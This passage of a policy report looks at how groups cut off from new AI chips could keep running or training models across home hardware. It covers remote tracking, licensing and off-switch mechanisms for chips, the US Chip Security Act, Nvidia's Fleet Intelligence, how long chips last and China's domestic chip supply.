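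Estimates for phones vary much more. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the phones made from 2020 to 2024 have a combined peak speed equal to that of about 156 million H100s. Its figures imply that manufacturers sold two billion phones in 2024, but the real number was about 1.2 billion. It also compares the chips at 32-bit precision, and an H100 is more than 30 times faster at the eight-bit arithmetic AI models can use than at 32-bit. Phones speed up at low precision too, but probably by less.

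*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) gives a lower estimate, counting only the eight hours a day when a device might be charging. On that basis, it takes 69 phones or 15 good laptops to match one data-centre GPU, so a billion phones would match about 14 million GPUs.

Very little of this consumer hardware is usable for large models. A laptop sold with 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory often has 10 or less to spare for training, according to *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025). Phones are also limited by their batteries. DeLong points out that security settings keep outsiders from using most idle machines.

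The computing power people have actually contributed is a better guide. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, uses people's spare computing power to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 calculations per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That equals about 41,000 H100s at 32-bit precision, compared with the 156 million implied by Shen and colleagues' phone total.

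### Running one model across many homes

People whose machines are each too small to run a model could run it together. Each machine would hold a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. For each token, it would run its layers and send the result to the next machine. The last machine would choose the next token and send it back to the first.

The messages between machines are small. For Llama 3.1 405B, each machine passes 16,384 numbers per token to the next, or about 33 kilobytes. Epoch puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, so sending that would take about four milliseconds.

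Delay is a bigger problem, because each token depends on the ones before it. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one home to another, seven homes sharing Llama 3.1 405B would get two or three tokens a second, which is slow but readable. Forty-four homes sharing Kimi K3 would wait more than two seconds for each token. A reasoning model may write 5,000 tokens to finish an answer, which would take about three hours at that speed. The model also stops running if one machine goes offline and no other holds the same layers.

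The machines can work on many requests at once, so a network that answers one person slowly can still get through a lot of work overnight. Prime Intellect, a US company that organises computing over the internet, split models this way in its SYNTHETIC-2 project to generate training data, which doesn't require quick replies.

A group that wants quick answers would do better to put the cards in one room, where the delay almost disappears. At the 2025 price, 44 cards would cost about $110,000, a quarter of the price of the eighteen H100s that would hold the same weights. A university department or a small company could afford that. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the US think tank IAPS, mentions reports of Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards for AI work, which would reduce the number needed. But 44 cards have 1,408 gigabytes of memory, over the 1,280-gigabyte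 limit that MIRI added to its treaty.

### Training over the internet

Training is much harder to spread out. In the usual method, called data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, the machines send one another the changes they computed for every weight, and all apply the average. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days at 60 megabits per second. Epoch calculates that the 235,000 exchanges in the full training run would take 5,000 years. Shen and colleagues leave out this traffic when they claim that 60,723 iPhones could "ideally" match the chips that trained the same model.

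Researchers have found several ways to reduce it:

- Machines can train alone for longer between exchanges. A method called DiLoCo lets them take up to 500 steps on their own with a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of machines, and Epoch extrapolates that 10,000 of them would need about six times as much computation for the same result.
- They can send less detail, by rounding each change to four or eight bits or sending only the largest changes.
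- They can split the model by layers, as in shared inference, so that no machine needs to hold all of it. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the computation, so larger models lose proportionally less time to slow connections.

Volunteers and companies have used these methods in real runs.

| Run | Weights | Who could join | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
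| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | 1 trillion tokens, about 6 × 10^22 calculations |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Still under way in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Anyone | Largest of its kind when its developers reported it |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | Anyone | 500 billion tokens, about 2.6 × 10^22 calculations |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results competitive with those of similar-sized models trained in data centres, though its developers acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. It also refers to ordinary internet links, but we can infer little from this about the machines they connect.

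Pluralis-8B is closer to what a dispersed population could do. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, reports that most of the model's 330 contributors used consumer graphics cards. They trained it in 40 days. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for their treaty, sixteen H100s in one room could have done the work in about 19 days.

The design of Pluralis-8B also has a drawback for anyone worried about losing access. Each participant holds one stage of the model, and nobody ever has the full weights. Pluralis presents this as a way for contributors to own a model together and earn money from it. But no contributor could keep a working copy, so if the network broke up, the model could be lost.

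At the end of 2025, Epoch found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs, so internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organisers would have to find enough machines.

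Folding@home's peak speed, kept up for 100 days, would give about 2 × 10^25 calculations. That is roughly what the largest released Chinese model had used by October 2026, before subtracting the losses from slow connections. Epoch's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could train a model with 3 × 10^27 calculations. Bitcoin's owners invested because the network pays them, though, and an outlawed training project would find it hard to advertise for contributors and pay them. (Bitcoin's own machines are no help, since their chips do only one kind of calculation.)

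*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the same methods let hyperscalers train one model across several distant sites of their own. Hyperscalers have faster links and far more chips, so they may gain more from this research than volunteers do.

### Using, adapting or training

A dispersed population could keep using existing models. Millions of people could run small ones, and groups with a few dozen good graphics cards could run the largest open ones.

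Owners could also adapt their models. An owner can keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra numbers, which takes far less memory than training the whole model. This is enough to improve a model's performance in a local language or train it to write reports in a company's style. The CocktailSGD research project has fine-tuned models of up to 20 billion weights while compressing the traffic between machines.

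Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines even better. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens the attempts that worked. Most of the work is inference, which each machine can do alone, sending back only text. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-weight INTELLECT-2 this way on more than 800 nodes, starting from an existing Qwen model. The company then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised cluster, which suggests that even specialists in this method prefer a data centre when they can get one.

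Training a new model from scratch would make little sense for most of these groups. Epoch estimates that INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, is about as capable as a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion, which anyone could already download and run on a phone. Volunteers would need hundreds of times more computation than INTELLECT-1 used to produce anything better than the models people had saved. Until then, a population cut off from new releases could improve its old models at particular jobs, but would fall further behind whoever still had the data centres.

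## Can AI chips be tracked or disabled remotely?

An actor who could control chips over a network would not need to enter the buildings that hold them. Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for functions that might allow this. They are part of the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages it) or other software on the server, and they let someone verify or limit where and how the chip is used.

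Arguments about "tracking" and "kill switches" often run together three functions that give their operator very different powers.

| Function | How it works | Whose secret key matters | What happens if the owner cuts the chip off from outside | Status on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip signs a reply and a server times it | The chip's | The check fails, but the chip keeps running | Nvidia requires it of some customers |
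| Renewable licence | The chip runs only while it holds a valid signed permit | The licensor's | The chip stops when its permit runs out | Proposed |
| Off switch | The chip stops when it receives a signed command | The sender's | The command never arrives, and the chip keeps running | Nvidia says its chips have none |

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification relies on a pair of keys that the manufacturer creates for each chip. The secret key stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It has three steps:

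1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, usually a random number so that the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the message and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the verifier. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and signing the reply takes time. A cautious verifier might allow for radio links, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and set the limit at 1,500 km.

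Response times can locate a chip precisely enough for many purposes. Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, is nearly 2,000 km from the main island of Hainan, China's southernmost province. A chip that answers a server in Johor within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from the Chinese border, so to confirm that a chip there isn't in China, a server would have to be in or near the city and get an answer in about a millisecond. The time the chip takes to sign its answer would then be a large part of the measurement.

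An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean a distant chip or a congested network. A missing reply is even harder to interpret. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before being set up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Chips in boxes can't reply, so whoever runs the checks has to decide how long a chip may go without replying before an inspector visits.

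The method is cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out, and that the world would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, roughly the price of 100 to 500 H100s. A demonstration on H100s used Google cloud servers instead of new ones. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake.

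### Licences that run out

A location check only provides information about where a chip is, and the chip works as before until someone acts on that information. With a renewable licence, the chip itself enforces a decision not to renew.

The best-known version is offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues examined in a 2024 working paper for RAND, a US research organisation. The licensor signs a short file that gives one specific chip an allowance of time or computation. The owner loads the file, and the chip checks the signature against the licensor's public key, which the manufacturer stored on the chip. The chip counts down the allowance as it works and needs a new file when the allowance runs out. The owner can load the file from a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.

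Counting computation is easier than counting days, because an unconnected chip has no trustworthy source for the date. The counter must keep its count through a power cut and never run backwards, or the owner could use the same licence twice.

Designers can choose what happens when a chip's licence lapses. The chip might refuse to start, run at a fraction of its speed, or lose its fast connections to other chips. In the last case, the owner could still run small models but could no longer train a large one, so they would lose only part of their access to AI.

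Suppose every chip needs a new licence every 90 days and renewals are spread evenly over that time. If the licensor stopped issuing licences, a third of the chips would stop working within 30 days and all of them within 90. Longer licences would give owners more time to respond to a cut-off or a failure at the licensor, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

Control over the chips depends on who holds the signing key, which could be the manufacturer, a government agency or several bodies sharing control. If five bodies hold keys and a licence needs all five signatures, any one of them can cut everyone off by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only one signature, all five must refuse before anyone loses access, but any one of them can also license smuggled chips. If it needs three, it takes three refusals to stop the chips and three corrupt or careless bodies to license a smuggler.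 A group of countries could choose the number according to which danger worries it more, but no number protects completely against both.

Companies routinely sell hardware with locked functions. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with some features locked until the customer pays for them. Offline licensing would lock the whole chip rather than only extra features, and would replace the one-time payment with permission that someone must keep renewing.

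### Off switches

A chip with an off switch runs by default until it receives a stop command. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian soldiers had taken farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found it had been locked remotely. Those machines had a wireless link, but data-centre chips can run behind a firewall or with no outside connection, where a stop command can't reach them.

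If chips need regularly renewed licences to run, a thief with the licensor's key could issue licences to anyone, which would defeat the control but leave every chip running. A thief with the key to an off switch could shut down chips that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. An attack that kept a licensor offline for long enough would also stop chips, one by one, as their licences ran out.

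Manufacturers can also restrict a chip to certain kinds of work. In 2021 Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping that miners would leave the cards for gamers. A few weeks later Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had found ways around the limits on later cards too. This is only one case, and miners had an unusually direct financial incentive, but people who had lost all other access to AI would also be motivated to get around such limits.

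### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 US Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Later that month he and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which included the tracking but not the startup ban. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

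Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Timed replies to a landmark server would qualify, as would periodic inspections or regular confirmations from a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips. Commerce would choose which mechanism to require, so the Act might not add any function to the chips themselves.

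Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections are only "periodic". Owners who know the date of a visit can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice.

Under the Chip Security Act's most disputed clause, nothing in the text may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause doesn't prohibit kill switches, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

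Commerce would also have two years to study further measures, including "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and could then require those it found suitable. A July 2025 U.S. House of Representatives draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) explicitly listed ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips among the subjects to study. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that such a study could lead to slowed chips or a kill switch. The June 2026 text no longer names that item, but "any other method" is broad enough to cover it. A manufacturer could reasonably argue in court that Congress never meant to allow a kill switch, but a government willing to stretch its powers could cite that phrase.

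The timetable is slow. If the amendment became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to propose its rules by late September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year. The further measures might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The Chip Security Act was still pending on 3 December 2026, although lawmakers hoped to act before the end of the year. A scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer under investigation for smuggling, had given the chip bills new momentum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the proposals up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing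 legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The results would support Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Earlier that month, Nvidia had reportedly made the tool a condition for Southeast Asian companies that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

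Fleet Intelligence is a program that the customer installs on its servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as open-source, read-only software that collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It works with Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin families, but uses cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine only on the newer two. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that the program estimates location partly from network delays. Because it only reads data, it can't switch a chip off.

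Its reach is still small. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted for the end of 2025 if each GPU counts as one H100, or about 1% if all are Blackwell chips, which have a little over twice the computing power. Epoch expected the world total to roughly triple during 2026, so the current share is probably well below 1%.

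Nvidia also has to decide what to do with a customer that removes the program or stops replying. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures. Its strongest sanction is probably to refuse further sales, as it did with Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. A cloud company that needs next year's chips has much more to lose from this than one that already has all the chips it wants.

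### Backdoors, the Clipper chip and the H20

Nvidia has long opposed giving anyone remote power over its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hardwired control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would destroy customers' trust in American technology. He said such a control differs from the phone feature for finding or wiping a lost device, which the owner can choose to use.

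The post's main precedent is the Clipper chip. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted this chip, designed by the National Security Agency, for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Police with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people outside government bought the chip, and the administration abandoned it within a few years.

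Supporters of the Chip Security Act respond that a location check has little in common with Clipper, which gave the government a way to read people's conversations. A chip's signed reply reveals roughly where the chip is and nothing about the data it is processing. Each chip also keeps its own secret key, so there is no central store of keys. The supporters seem right. Nvidia weakened the case against tracking when it made location checks compulsory for some customers. It had also told Foster privately that his tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

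The comparison with Clipper fits licences and off switches much better. Both would give a central body power over other people's machines, and a thief, a court or a new government could take over that power. Clipper also failed partly because customers could buy other encryption products or use free software. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives while Nvidia holds most of the market, so they might have to accept a control that telephone users could refuse.

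China's complaint about Nvidia shows that suspicion of remote controls in chips can spread before any such controls exist. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and claims by American experts that location and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Bloomberg reported in August that Beijing had nevertheless urged companies to avoid the H20.

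The regulator had other reasons to object, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But its worry had some basis, because Foster had publicly proposed chips that would not start without the right licence, and a foreign buyer cannot easily check what firmware might do after a future update.

American chip companies fear that more customers will draw the same conclusion. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion column by a former congressman, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The column also says that when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Huawei's AI chip shipments in China are already growing quickly, from more than 300,000 in the first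 half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Huizenga's amendment partly addresses the concern by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

### What could be added to chips already sold?

Location checks could probably be added to many existing data-centre chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, according to the company's documentation. IAPS estimated that a rollout might take as little as six months, compared with the two to three years usually needed for major changes to a chip's design.

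In principle, a firmware update could also add licensing. Petrie's 2024 proposal for doing this requires a chip that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, cannot be returned to an older version, and has protected memory for the licence count. Based on public documentation, the H100 appeared to meet these conditions. Petrie acknowledged that without new hardware the system would be open to physical attacks, but such attacks would need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

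In both cases the owner has to install the update. Nvidia can't force an owner to accept new firmware, but it could apply pressure by making new drivers, repairs or technical support depend on the update. An owner who only wants to keep running an existing model could go without these and stay on the old software.

This limits what an update adds to a consolidator's power. The hyperscalers would install one if their government ordered it, but that government could just order them to shut the machines down without it. The mechanism would matter most for chips that independent companies, universities and states hold abroad, and those owners have the most reason to refuse the update. Gaming cards would be even harder to control this way. Huizenga's amendment doesn't direct Commerce to cover chips that were not designed or marketed for AI data centres, or any chips inside the United States.

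### How a consolidator could use the tools

An anti-smuggling system would first give a consolidator a list of chips. Under the amendment, Commerce could record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. It would also help a government seize the chips, as would the register in MIRI's draft treaty.

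Location checks could also be used to enforce new rules without any change to the chips. A system that confirms a chip is in Malaysia rather than China could also confirm that it is in one of twenty approved buildings. The consolidator would only have to change the list of approved locations, then cut off supplies and support to owners whose chips were found to be anywhere else.

Licensing would be a much larger step, because it works across borders. French police could keep American agents out of a data centre in France, but they couldn't sign a valid licence for its chips. If the only signing key were in the United States, every country that used the chips would depend on continued American permission, and so would users in the United States if the rules later extended to chips there. Nvidia could hold the same power without government authority if it kept the key. The Chinese government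 could require the same of Huawei.

Tracking might also widen access to chips now. The Act's supporters expect that reliable tracking would let Washington relax export controls and allow sales to more countries, which is one of the House draft's stated aims. This benefit doesn't depend on being able to stop a chip, because a signed reply is enough to show that a shipment stayed where it was supposed to go. A government that wants to reassure buyers could let independent experts inspect the firmware to confirm that it does nothing more.

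That kind of technical limit protects owners better than the Act's kill-switch clause. An actor able to rewrite the law could repeal the clause, but it would still have to persuade owners of chips built without a licensing function to install an update.

An actor seeking control could build licensing into every new chip and wait. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling every year, chips sold before the change would make up a third of the total after one year and about 11% after two. Their owners could still use them freely, but the other 89% of the world's AI computing power would need someone's permission to run.

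## How long would existing chips last without new ones?

Owners of chips that nobody can disable remotely could keep using them until they broke. A consolidator might leave those chips alone and stop their owners from getting more. The chips would then gradually fail while the consolidator bought newer ones in far greater numbers.

### Where supply could be stopped

Making an AI chip takes several steps that very few companies can perform. One is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which cost more than €200 million each, according to TechCentral. Its biggest customer is TSMC, which makes around 90% of the most advanced chips.

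An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Outside China, nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then places the memory beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a packaging method called CoWoS. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the two, and Epoch AI found that CoWoS was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value in 2025, leaving everyone else to compete for the rest.

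All four designers are American, and Nvidia's chips alone provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The US government could therefore stop most sales to outsiders through orders to a handful of American companies. It can also pressure foreign suppliers. In 2020 it required a licence to make chips for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could each block exports from their own companies, but none controls every stage.

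A consolidator would probably cut off deliveries of finished chips first, because it would want the factories to keep running for its own benefit. Stopping an earlier stage of production would take longer to have an effect. Epoch AI assumes a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing a Huawei chip that uses it, and chips already in production could still reach customers during that time.

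Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported in May 2024 that ASML can shut off its EUV machines remotely. ASML declined to comment to TNW (2024), a technology news site. US officials had worried that China might capture TSMC's machines by invading Taiwan, and ASML had reportedly assured the Dutch government that it could disable them. The machines need regular servicing and software updates, so their owners can't avoid the manufacturer as easily as someone running an AI chip offline can. ASML could also stop sending engineers and wait for the machines to fail. But disabling TSMC's machines would stop production for Nvidia and other American chip designers too, so it makes much less sense as a way for a leader to cut off its customers than as a way to keep the factories from an invader.

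### Interruptions and dead chips

The best-known failure figures come from companies that train large models, and most of them count interruptions rather than lost chips. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work on the same calculation, so one fault can stop them all. Meta had to restart the training of its OPT-175B model more than 105 times on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, or about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

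*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a "hardware-operable failure", the training program stops or hangs but can resume on the same chips. A memory error, for example, may end the program without damaging the chip. A "fatal failure" requires a hardware reset, repair or replacement first. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the programs was enough in 73% of cases. We can't tell how many chips died in the remaining failures, since some may have needed only a reset.

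Newer chips may have more errors without wearing out sooner. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more than twice as much memory. Newer chips are also better at confining an error to one program. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research supercomputer, and found that the GPU System Processor, a small controller that helps manage the chip, was the part most prone to errors. It projects that a larger system would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover for GPUs that were dead or awaiting repair.

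None of these studies measured what share of chips dies permanently each year, but their fault counts allow a rough estimate. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta traced 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory, or about nine a year for every 100 chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a 3,000-GPU cluster that averaged 56.6 hours between failures at best, or about five a year for every 100 GPUs. If every fault had destroyed a chip, yearly losses would have been about 9% and 5%.

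If a share *r* of the remaining chips dies each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The last two rows of the table show much worse cases, in which every hardware failure disables a chip and nobody can repair or replace it. They are based on the failure rates of 2% to 5% a month that IBM reported for its own AI systems, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

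| Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 22% (2% a month) | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years |
| 46% (5% a month) | 5% | 0.2% | 1.1 years |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because hardware failures include faults in cables, power supplies and other parts that an owner can replace. But they show how much the lifespan of existing chips depends on repair. Data centres now send faulty chips back to the manufacturer or buy new ones, and a consolidator that stopped chip sales could stop replacements too. The calculation also assumes that a chip is equally likely to fail in every year of its life, but electronics often fail at a higher rate as they get old.

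### How owners could make chips last

Owners could keep more machines running by combining parts from broken ones. Suppose a university has 100 servers with eight GPUs each and loses 9% of the GPUs every year. After five years, about 62% of the GPUs would still work, but only about two servers would have all eight original GPUs. If technicians moved the working GPUs between servers, they could fill about 62 servers. Failed memory is harder to replace than a failed fan because it sits in the same package as the processor, so a repair shop would usually have to swap the whole module.

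People who expected a cut-off could also buy spares. The one-byte version of Llama 3.1 405B needs eight H100s. To have eight working chips after ten years, a group would have to start with about 21 if it lost 9% a year, or 14 if it lost 5%. It would have eight left only on average, so a cautious group would buy more.

Running chips cooler and below full power should also slow wear, but the studies above don't measure by how much. Faults are also less disruptive for people who only use existing models than for companies that train new ones, because each small group of chips can run its own copy of a model and a fault stops only that copy.

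### Why falling behind matters sooner than wear

Suppose outsiders hold 10% of the world's AI computing power and can't add to it, while the leader holds the other 90% and triples its computing power every year. After three years the leader has 27 times as much, and the outsiders' share has fallen to 10 / (10 + 90 × 27), or about 0.4%, even if none of their chips has failed.

Tripling every year is now a little faster than the trend. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, measured in 8-bit calculations. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision,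 had grown 4.6-fold, because newer chips have improved faster at that work than at simple arithmetic.

| Yearly growth of the leader's stock | Outsiders' share after 1 year | Outsiders' share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (a marked slowdown) | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 2.5-fold (growth of chip sales) | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 2.6-fold (latest growth of capacity) | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| 3-fold | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 4.6-fold (capacity for running agents) | 2.4% | 0.1% |

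Wear would reduce the outsiders' share only slightly more. At a 9% yearly loss, they would lose a quarter of their chips in three years, and if the leader's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would fall to about 0.5% instead of 0.7%. That growth may not last, since the leader needs buildings and electricity for every new chip. Epoch sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. If war closed TSMC's factories to everyone, the leader's growth would mostly stop too, and the outsiders would keep close to their 10% share.

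The H100 lost importance quickly. Nvidia began selling it in 2022, and by January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI found that older Nvidia generations tend to contribute less than half of the company's total AI computing power about four years after they appear.

An old chip runs the same model at the same speed even as its share of the world's computing power shrinks. Ten percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100-equivalents. If those were all H100s, they could run about 250,000 copies of the one-byte-per-parameter version of Llama 3.1 405B. If 9% of the chips were lost each year, the rest could still run about 97,000 copies after ten years. Those copies would be useful to a hospital or a newspaper, but they wouldn't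 help a country compete with a leader that had billions of dollars' worth of newer machines.

### China's own chips

The calculation above assumes that outsiders get no new chips. China is best placed to avoid that, since Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

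US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC prints its finest circuits with older machines that need several passes, and it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

In the near term, Huawei's supply of memory is tighter than its supply of processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. The firm calculated that Huawei could make tens of millions of processors a year if it had all of that capacity. But Chinese memory makers have only just begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities.

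Stockpiles have covered much of the shortage. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that 430,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips use the rest of the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use other smuggled memory, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

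Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models, Huawei's output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. With an optimistic expansion of China's memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

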